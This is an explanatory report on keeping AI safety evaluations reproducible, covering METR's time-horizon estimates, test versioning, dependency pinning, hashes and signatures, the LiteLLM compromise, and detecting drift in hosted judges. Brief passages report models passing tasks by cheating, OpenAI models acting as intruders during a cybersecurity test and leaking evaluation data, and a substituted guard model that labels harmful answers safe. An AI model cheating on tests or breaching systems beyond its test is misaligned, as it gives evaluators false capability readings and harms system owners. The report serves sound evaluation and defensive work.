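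For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the 50% point is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at 8 hours with a slope of 1, and at about 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9.

Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures predate this correction, so those for the strongest models were probably somewhat too high. METR could fix the mistake by recomputing the estimates from stored results, even for models that no longer exist.

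METR then tested other reasonable analysis choices. Fitting different curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Capping every task at eight hours, because the longest times are probably overestimates, lowered them by 10% to 15%. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. This happened because the fitted curve drops more steeply without occasional failures on easy tasks.

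The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

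Changes in analysis seem to affect trends less than they affect individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. New tasks don't affect all models equally, which is how METR's January update could shorten the doubling time by a fifth.

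### Version numbers for tests

Most testers don't publish side-by-side runs, but they can at least tell readers when a test has changed. The UK AI Security Institute does this for Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that run in Inspect. Since 18 February 2026, each test has had a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A, under the N-X scheme described in the institute's *Task Versioning*.

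In a version label of the form N-X, such as 3-A, the number N goes up when a change could make a model's new results no longer comparable with its old ones. Such changes include edits to the prompts, dataset or scoring, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter X changes when users have to call the test differently, for instance because a setting has a new name. Scores from 3-A therefore remain comparable with scores from 3-B but may not be comparable with scores from 4-A.

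The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the versioning scheme with MLE-Bench, a test in which models enter machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, dropped a competition about right whales because its data had become unavailable. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per item. A model with more time may submit better work, so a newer model tested on version 4 could outscore an older one tested on version 3 partly or entirely because of the longer limit.

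The number describes only the test, but much of the code that affects scores belongs to Inspect. When Inspect began to accept answer letters in bold, scores on a multiple-choice test could rise without any change to the test's own files. The UK AI Security Institute's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two results as comparable if their logs show the same N, which is too lenient if the tester upgraded Inspect in between. The logs also record the Inspect version, and a careful reader should compare that too.

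### Rerun old models or freeze the test?

When N has changed, the guide suggests either rerunning the old model on the new version of the test or running the new model on the old version. In the guide's example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. GPT-4o scores 92.0% when rerun on version 4, and GPT-5 scores 94.0% when run on version 3. The UK AI Security Institute made these numbers up to illustrate the method, so they aren't evidence of how either model performs. With the example's standard errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, gaps this small in real results could easily be due to chance.

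If an update to an evaluation library changes only the answer parser, the judge or the statistics, the tester can apply the new code to stored answers instead of running the model again. A new prompt, time limit or scaffold changes what the model does, so the tester needs new runs.

The main argument for freezing library versions is that it keeps scores comparable, because both models are tested with the same prompts, limits and scoring. Freezing also makes it harder for a developer to try several versions and report the most flattering result, and it protects against malicious updates like the one that hit LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models.

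Freezing often takes less work, too. For each model, METR runs every task six times, around 1,000 runs in all, and checks the results for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Rerunning a dozen old models would multiply that work.

Rerunning also requires access to the old models. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3, two of the 14 models that METR re-estimated in January. After the shutdown, most testers who want to compare a new model with either of them will have to use a test they ran while the old model was still available, and leave that test unchanged.

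A test can break even when its code is pinned. The tester can install an old version of Inspect Evals by specifying the exact commit (a saved state of the code), but this doesn't bring back the whale competition, whose data is gone. The guide's installation command also doesn't specify a version of Inspect, so the tester has to pin that separately.

A pinned version of Inspect may be too old to run new models properly. Until a fix on 31 October 2026, Claude models that Inspect didn't recognise could fail with an error if an agent's tools changed during a test. If a tester counted such errors as failures, a new model would look less capable than it is, and therefore safer in a test of dangerous abilities.

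The case for updating is that old tests get worse. Freezing a library preserves its known bugs, and some, like the bold-letter bug, affect some models more than others. METR had good reason to remove tasks that models could pass by cheating, since a model that cheats gets credit for ability it may not have.

Answers can also leak into training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. Leaving these tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from five research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is probably good at this kind of work. Still, a test with only private tasks would have avoided the question of whether the model had trained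 on public ones.

Finally, tests saturate when the best models pass nearly everything, and the score then no longer shows how capable those models are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated a month after its release. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This weakens a safety case that must show a model's ability stays below some limit, because the test can't reliably distinguish a horizon slightly above 16 hours from one far above it.

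METR responded with another update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. Such tasks extend the range of the test, but they rely on human judgment, which a later tester can't reproduce by installing the same software.

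For a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, it is better to keep using the old version of the test, as long as it still distinguishes the models and its faults affect both about equally. If the test has saturated or a bug favours one model, the tester should update the test and rerun the old model. If the old model is no longer available, it is better to drop the comparison than to compare scores from different versions.

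A claim that a model falls within a fixed limit doesn't require a comparison with an older model, so the developer can use the best current test. But the limit may need adjusting when the test changes. Three hours on Time Horizon 1 isn't equivalent to three hours on Time Horizon 1.1, since GPT-5 scored differently on the two versions. A developer who announces a limit should name the version it applies to, and explain any later adjustment before testing the next model.

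In the first round after an update, it is worth running the new model on both the old and new versions. The old version's score extends the existing series, and the new version's score starts its replacement. The difference between the two scores shows how much the update matters for that model, which would have been useful to METR's readers for GPT-5.

### The end of OpenAI's Evals service

Testers can freeze a library only if they have a copy of it. Users of OpenAI's Evals never had one, because the service ran on OpenAI's servers. Developers used it to define tests, run them and grade the outputs. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Evals. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the shutdown was set for 30 November. OpenAI set the same shutdown date for its reusable prompts, which developers stored with the company and called from their own code. A test that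 relied on both could therefore lose its software and its prompts at once.

OpenAI recommends moving from Evals to Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications. It notes that Promptfoo doesn't simply reproduce the Evals interface, and users who follow its migration guide rebuild each test by hand. A rebuilt test may treat borderline answers differently even if it has the same name and items. As with a retired judge, only users who saved the old verdicts can still check for such differences.

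OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which now describes itself on GitHub as part of OpenAI. Promptfoo remains open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it.

OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo changes little for people leaving Evals. They already depended on OpenAI, and now they can at least keep a copy of the software. It matters more to anyone who chose Promptfoo as an outside check on OpenAI's models or as a neutral way to compare them with competitors' models. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, and it now controls the official version of Promptfoo, including its default settings and which bugs get fixed first.

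This isn't evidence of bias. Public code makes crude favouritism easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice a default judge that happens to score one company's style of answer too generously. Testers can reduce this risk by pinning a release, choosing the judge and its prompt themselves, and running a sample of the same items through a library with a different owner, such as Inspect.

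## What do version pins, hashes and signatures prove?

Whether people who pin a release of an evaluation library get the same code next year depends on what they pinned. The owner chooses the version number, whereas a hash depends only on the content. A signature ties the content to whoever signed it, but none of the three shows that the content is good.

### Names, version numbers and tags

The weakest reference is a name with a version number, such as "Llama Guard 3". It identifies the release the tester meant to use. But Meta released Llama Guard 3 in several sizes, and readers can't tell from the name and number whether their files match the tester's.

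Version numbers are more reliable when the host enforces them. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, doesn't let a project upload a changed file under an old filename, so version 1.82.6 of a package should stay the same.

In Git, the version-control system behind GitHub and Hugging Face, a tag is a readable label such as "v1.0" attached to one saved state of the files, called a commit. The owner can move the tag to a different commit, and so can anyone who steals the owner's credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers two attacks on Python packages, advises developers to refer to exact commits instead of tags.

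A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model at the old address.

A stranger's model can replace the original without users noticing. If the owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and users of the old address get the stranger's model without interruption.

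Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which still offered models from deleted accounts. They registered the abandoned account names, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the environments that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that loaded models from addresses anyone could claim. Google now scans for such models daily.

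The demonstrations showed how to break into computers, but the same trick could corrupt a safety test. A tester who loads a guard model by name could get a substitute that labels harmful answers as safe.

### Commit hashes and file hashes

Git computes a commit hash from the files in a repository and the history behind them. If the owner edits a file, the new version gets a new hash. A stranger who takes over an account name can't recreate the old commit, so a tester who requests it gets either the original files or an error. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend pinning the commit, and also keeping a private copy for sensitive uses, since a hash can't restore a deleted repository.

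Git normally uses a hash function called SHA-1. Since 2017, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker generally has to prepare both files in advance, so this is mainly a concern if the original publisher is dishonest. A separate SHA-256 hash of each file protects against this. SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file that matches.

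A reader can use a hash to check a file from any source, including a colleague's hard drive, but needs a trustworthy copy of the hash from before any tampering. If a dataset's owner publishes the hash on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

Any change to a file produces a hash mismatch, whether someone corrects a label or saves the file with different line endings. Hash checks stop split-view poisoning because they are this strict.

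Hashes let users check a host's assurances for themselves. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Anyone who had recorded hashes before the intrusion could check whether the files they used had changed.

A hash can't show whether someone has copied a file. The intruders in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. If later models train on a leaked test, their scores can rise even though the test's hash hasn't changed.

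### A short manifest

A manifest is a list of the exact artifacts that a test used. This one covers an invented attack set, a guard model and a library:

```yaml
attack_set:
  name: example-lab/attack-prompts
  revision: <full commit hash>
  sha256: <hash of the prompt file>
guard_model:
  name: meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B
  revision: <full commit hash>
  sha256: <one hash for each weight file>
library:
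  name: litellm
  version: 1.82.6
  sha256: 164a3ef3e19f309e...
```

A real manifest would give every hash in full, and would also record the guard model's prompt and threshold.

The tester then has to make the software use these versions. In Inspect, the `revision` setting does this for a Hugging Face dataset:

```python
hf_dataset("example-lab/attack-prompts", split="test",
           revision="<full commit hash>")
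```

According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*, the `revision` setting also accepts a branch name. `revision="main"` loads whatever the main branch contains at the time, so it doesn't fix the dataset's version even though it looks like a pin.

By default, Inspect downloads a dataset once and reuses the saved copy. Without the setting, two people who run identical code can therefore get different prompts if one first ran it in March and the other in June.

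Inspect Harbor, which makes another collection of tests available in UK AISI's Inspect, loads the latest revision of a dataset unless the tester specifies one. The tester can specify a revision by its digest, a hash that also serves as an address. For a coding test called Aider Polyglot, the call is `aider_polyglot(ref="sha256:01e28d85e46b...")`, with the digest shortened here. Inspect Harbor's documentation lists the digest that "latest" referred to when its developers generated each test, so testers can copy it.

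### Lockfiles and containers

Installing a library usually also installs the libraries it depends on, and the ones they depend on. If the tester pins only the first library, the rest can change between runs. A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every package, including these dependencies, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

Many Python users record their installed packages with `pip freeze`, which lists versions but no hashes. According to PyPI's guidance, its output doesn't count as a lockfile.

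Lockfiles normally don't cover models or datasets that a program downloads while running. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) identified 1,059 uses of pretrained models in 401 open-source projects. It explains that models have no widely adopted equivalent of a package manager, and that developers often write a model's name directly into their code. So a tester who locks every library could still load a different judge model next month.

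A container image packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system files it needs. Its digest fixes all of these, including system software that a Python lockfile leaves out. A container tag such as "stable", like a Git tag, can later point to something different. Rebuilding an image from the same instructions can also produce different contents if the instructions download unpinned packages, so keeping the image itself is safer.

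A container image's digest doesn't cover the graphics processor or its driver, which belong to the computer that runs the container. It also doesn't pin anything the container fetches over the internet, such as verdicts from a hosted judge.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, so in a safety test it may carry every prompt and answer.

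The attack began with a different project, the security scanner Trivy. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy on 19 March with an access token it had stolen three weeks earlier by exploiting a misconfigured GitHub workflow.

LiteLLM's developers used an unpinned version of Trivy, a code scanner, in the automated system that tested and published their code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say they think a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the system's environment variables, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step shared one environment, so Trivy had access to the publishing credentials even though it only needed to scan code.

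The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malware searched for access keys and other secrets and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. The maintainers don't mention any changes to models' answers in their notices. But malicious code in LiteLLM could alter those answers, which would change a safety score even if the attack set and the judge stayed the same.

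LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains which users were at risk:

| Installation | Exposed? |
|---|---|
| Installed from PyPI without a version, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC | Yes, if it received 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
| Installed by another package that didn't pin LiteLLM | Yes, if it received either version |
| User's own container, built in that period without a pin | Yes, if it received either version |
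| Version 1.82.6 or earlier, not upgraded in that period | No |
| LiteLLM's official container image | No, because its developers had pinned the dependencies |
| Installed from the source code on GitHub | No, because the attackers changed only the PyPI packages |

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM's advice covers the period until 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. A tester checking whether an old run is suspect should use this period, the longest of the three.

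The download counts differ too. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Willison (2026), a software developer, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's count covers a longer period, which is enough to explain its higher total.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no version pin. It assumes about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the period, of which 119,000 is 46%. With Hnyk's figures, the same method gives 60%. Both estimates use a weekly average, but 24 March was a Tuesday, so if LiteLLM gets more installations on working days, the true share without a pin was lower.

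Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no pin that would have excluded the malicious versions. Many people could therefore have received the malware without knowing they used LiteLLM.

An ordinary version pin was enough protection here. The attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone, so anyone who pinned 1.82.6 got a clean copy even without checking its hash. A hash check would have mattered if the attackers had replaced an existing file.

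When someone creates a pin also matters. A lockfile created at 11:00 that morning could have recorded the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later hash check would have passed. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in, say, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have excluded both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within hours.

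Cooldowns and pins also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities and install urgent fixes early. Someone rerunning an old safety test may need the vulnerable version to reproduce the score. They can reduce the risk by running the test on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

### Signatures

A publisher signs an artifact with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, for signing AI models.

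A model usually consists of many files, so the format uses one signature for a list of all their hashes. The list can also include the hashes of dataset files. To verify a model, the user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

With a signature, users don't need to know the right hash in advance. They can check that a file came from a publisher they trust, even if they downloaded it from another website. Signatures are less useful for reproducing a test. If a publisher signed both an original guard model and a retrained version, both signatures would be valid, and only the hashes would show which one the tester used.

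Users also need to check who made the signature. The format accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. LiteLLM has signed its container images since the attack, and it recommends downloading the public key from a specific commit. A tag would also lead to the key, but someone might move it to a different commit.

A valid signature doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the private key. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key with its other credentials, the attackers could probably have signed the malware too. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by letting publishers sign with short-lived keys tied to a login account.

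*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes three kinds of signed claim, in which a publisher vouches for an artifact's content, how it was made, or a property such as a test score. Each claim has the form "as attested by identity A", so it is only as reliable as A.

Suppose a developer signs a statement that its guard model is 95% accurate on a certain test. The signature proves that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If a tenth of the test's labels are wrong, the score is misleading even though the signature is valid. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

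There seems to be no published count of how many open models or attack sets carry signatures, but some model catalogues have started using them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports adding the signing format to Google's Kaggle. The signing tool is still young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels that release "alpha".

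Signing is also far from universal in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested* (2026) examined 5.87 billion Git commits and found signatures on 17.6%.

### Signed build records

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the publisher made it. A build record provides this information by listing the source code and the process that produced the file.

Two standards work together here. In-toto provides a format for signed statements, each of which identifies an artifact by its hash and describes something about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and sets three levels of protection:

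- At level 1, a build record exists.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users define.

A record like this could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases. Early evidence from LiteLLM suggested that the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly, so the packages would have lacked a record from that process. PyPI offers such records to projects that use its Trusted Publishers system, which also replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. LiteLLM adopted the system after the attack.

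LiteLLM's developers had to compare 20 earlier PyPI releases by hand with the corresponding commits in the public source code, and all of them matched. A hash alone can't establish that a release matches its public source, because a package can match its published hash and still contain code that never appeared in the public repository.

A useful record for a judge would give the hashes of the base model, training data and finished weights, along with the commit of the training code. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, a tool that produces signed records of this kind during training. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

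An accurate build record can describe a bad build. If a compromised tool had altered LiteLLM inside the official release process, the malicious package could have received a genuine record. Investigators could have used that record to trace the problem afterwards, but the package would probably have passed an automatic check.

### Bills of materials, Croissant and datasheets

A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX has covered AI models and datasets since version 3.0 (2024), and CycloneDX since version 1.5 (2023). *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing standards still don't capture the full complexity of AI systems.

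Bills of materials are especially useful after an incident. If every safety claim came with one, an auditor could search them for "litellm 1.82.7" and find the affected tests within minutes. But a bill is only an inventory, and its author can make mistakes or leave things out. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it.

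Erfan and colleagues tested how much information an automatic tool could gather. They generated CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had all the required fields, but those fields do little more than identify the model. Information about limitations and responsible use was often sparse or missing. The tool takes its information from the model's page, so it can't supply what the owner left out.

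Training data is a particularly large gap in provenance records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models had page metadata that declared their training datasets. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a judge was trained on the same prompts it grades.

Croissant and datasheets describe datasets in more detail. Croissant, a machine-readable format from MLCommons, can give the location and hash of each file and explain the structure of the data, such as which column contains the prompt and which contains the label. This reduces the risk that two testers load the same file differently.

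A datasheet is a document, written for people, that records why a dataset exists, who collected and labelled it, what they removed, and whether old versions will remain available. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. A datasheet for an attack set could show that one person made all the labels, which no hash or file description would reveal, but readers still have to trust that what it says is true.

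Many datasets lack even basic documentation. *Permissive-Washing* found no README file for 35% of the 3,338 datasets in its sample. Hugging Face displays the README as a dataset's main description, so it is the natural place for a datasheet or a link to one.

### Same weights, different outputs

Two testers can load the same guard model, check every hash, send it the same answer and still get different verdicts. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result:

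$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3) = 0.6$$

Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests they handle together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a tiny difference in scores can change which word the model chooses next when two options are nearly tied. At temperature zero, the model always takes the top-scoring word, but the scores can still change.

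*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-8B, an open model. It kept the model revision, prompt and decoding method fixed, and compared the output when the prompt ran alone with the output in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58 (a token is a word or part of one). In the other three batches, which had 32 or 128 prompts, the output was the same as when the prompt ran alone. One prompt is too few to estimate how often outputs diverge, but the result shows that pinned weights and temperature zero don't guarantee identical text.

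Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that accuracy and answer length varied even at temperature zero. It recommends calculating with 32-bit numbers to improve reproducibility, though these take twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

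*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero. It also describes specialised software that produces identical outputs whatever the batch size.

A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" straight away should change its verdict only on borderline cases when it runs on different hardware or serving software. Changed verdicts are probably more likely from a judge that first writes several paragraphs of reasoning, because its output has many more chances to diverge. Testers should therefore record the processor type, batch size, number format and serving software in the manifest, and save every verdict.

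### Models behind an interface

Users can't identify a hosted model by its hash because they never receive the weights, so they have to trust the snapshot name. They can hash the answers they get back, but this proves only that nobody has altered the saved copies.

*Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a `system_fingerprint` field to help track changes. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, a tester has reason to suspect that something else changed too. A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because users can't compute it themselves from the model's weights.

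Providers could also sign each answer together with a hash of the model that produced it. Sharif proposes such a system and reports that no production service has one. Signed answers would let a tester prove which model the provider had named as the source. The provider could still name the wrong model, by mistake or deliberately, unless tamper-resistant hardware confirmed which model had run. Erfan and colleagues describe research systems that use such hardware to record how developers trained a model. Users of today's hosted judges have only the provider's statements and the judge's own answers as evidence of which model ran.

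## How can drift be detected in a model that cannot be pinned?

A tester can't pin a hosted judge, but can check whether it still gives the same verdicts on the same answers. The simplest way is to use an anchor set, which is a fixed set of labelled items. The tester saves the judge's verdict on each item at the start, then has the judge score the set again before each later use. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended something similar to the maintainers of HELM.

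### Comparing verdicts one by one

In an invented example, a judge scores 200 stored answers in January and again in June:

| | Harmful in June | Safe in June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in January | 82 | 18 |
| Safe in January | 6 | 94 |

The reported rate falls by 6 points, from 50% to 44%. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester sets aside the 176 verdicts that stayed the same and looks at the 24 that flipped. If the judge hasn't changed and its verdicts only vary at random, flips in either direction are equally likely, like heads and tails. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

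$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.02$$

This is an exact version of a test McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided form to detect whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. A judge can become stricter or more lenient, so its users need the two-sided form above.

A tester who saw only the two averages, 50% and 44%, would probably miss the change. Treating them as results from two unrelated samples of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.23. That calculation allows for the chance that one sample had harder answers than the other, but here both averages come from the same answers.

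The same 6-point drop can also be strong or weak evidence, depending on the flips behind it:

| Harmful to safe | Safe to harmful | p |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 56 | 44 | 0.27 |

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out. If 12 verdicts changed in each direction, the rate would stay at 50% and McNemar's test would detect no change, though the judge might now be lenient about malware and strict about insults. Because even an unchanged judge flips some verdicts, the tester should also compare the number of flips with the number from an unchanged judge, for instance by scoring the anchors twice on the first day. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model on standard benchmarks, sometimes with different hardware or serving software, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, compared with 12% of the verdicts in the example.

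With 200 anchors, the test cannot detect a shift of 2.5 points or less at the usual 5% significance level, because even five flips all in one direction give a p of 0.06. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who checks every month could divide the 5% by twelve and require a p below 0.004, but then the 18-to-6 split would no longer be significant.

### Did the judge change, or the tested system?

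If a company uses a judge to monitor a product every day and the scores fall, either the product got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to tell the two apart.

People label the anchors once, before monitoring starts, and the labels then stay frozen. In the main experiments there are 200 anchors. After every fifth new answer from the product, the current judge rescores one anchor picked at random. Li then computes the gap between the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

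$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human label, and a lower gap means it is harsher. The baseline, $g_0$, is the average gap over all the anchors at the start, so a judge that was always a little harsh raises no alarm unless it changes.

To detect a change, Li places imaginary bets against the judge's stability. A bet starts with a stake of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies the stake by

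$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier anchors. This bet gains when the judge is harsher than at the start, and a second bet with the sign reversed gains when the judge is more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no choice of $\lambda$ can make the bet gain on average.

By Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair bet has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone looks. One of Li's datasets rates answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten bets. An alarm goes off when any stake reaches 100, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

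Suppose a judge starts scoring everything 0.1 lower. The gap falls by 0.05, and with $\lambda = 1$ the stake grows by 5% per anchor. The stake passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 new answers from the product.

A separate betting test watches the judge's scores on the product's new answers and raises an alarm if they drop. Li attributes the alarms as follows:

- If only the product test raises an alarm, the product has changed.
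- If only the anchor test raises an alarm, the judge has changed.
- If both do, Li blames the judge, provided the anchor alarm comes first or within a set number of answers after the product alarm. Otherwise Li blames the product.

The waiting period, or guard window, is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores on new answers, so the product alarm may go off first.

Li tested this on two public datasets of answers with human ratings. Each simulated run had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. In another, the judge stayed the same but got a stricter prompt.

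| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with no change, Li's anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The z-test in the last row compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every anchor. Li describes this as standard industry practice. Each comparison has a small chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of comparisons.

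The 60 out of 60 result slightly overstates how well the method works. The new version was more lenient than the old one, and the product test only checks for drops, so there was no risk that it would blame the product. In Li's comparison with other detectors, the same detection rate is 97%, probably because the comparison excludes two alarms that went off before the change.

The stricter prompt is the better test because it did lower the product's scores. The 110 correct results came with a guard window of 300 answers, and a window of 50 gave only 91. In half of the 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too, so anyone who gets that verdict still has to check whether the product has got worse.

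The method also needs many anchors. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth answer, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. In an artificial test with a much harsher judge and too few anchors, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

Even with 200 anchors, Li's method typically took about 500 answers to detect the new version, so a safety test with 400 prompts would end first. The method therefore suits continuous monitoring. For a safety test run a few times a year, it is better to rescore every anchor beforehand and use McNemar's test. Li's data are ratings of quality, so it is unclear how quickly the method would detect a change in judgments of harm.

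### What unchanged anchors don't rule out

Li's method assumes that only the judge can change the anchor scores. This is sound because the items and human labels are frozen and the product doesn't affect them. But stable anchor scores don't prove that the judge is unchanged, since a change can affect only kinds of output that the anchor set doesn't contain.

An anchor set from 2024 might consist of short English answers to direct requests. If an update makes the judge overlook harmful steps in the middle of a long agent transcript, its labels on those anchors will not change. Adding a few examples of the missed content may not be enough. Suppose 10 of the 200 anchors contain working malware, and after an update the judge labels five of them safe. Five changed labels give p = 0.06, which does not trigger an alarm, even though the judge now misses half of the malware. Li acknowledges this weakness,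 which arises because the method pools anchors from all topics.

A tester can reduce this problem by choosing anchors from every category of harm, attack and answer style in the test, and checking for flips within each category. Including borderline answers also helps, because they are the most likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression.

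However, a borderline set exaggerates the effect of drift on a real test. If 6% of borderline verdicts change, the rate in a test full of plain refusals may hardly move. It makes sense to keep both a borderline set to detect drift and a random sample of real test answers to estimate how much it changes the result.

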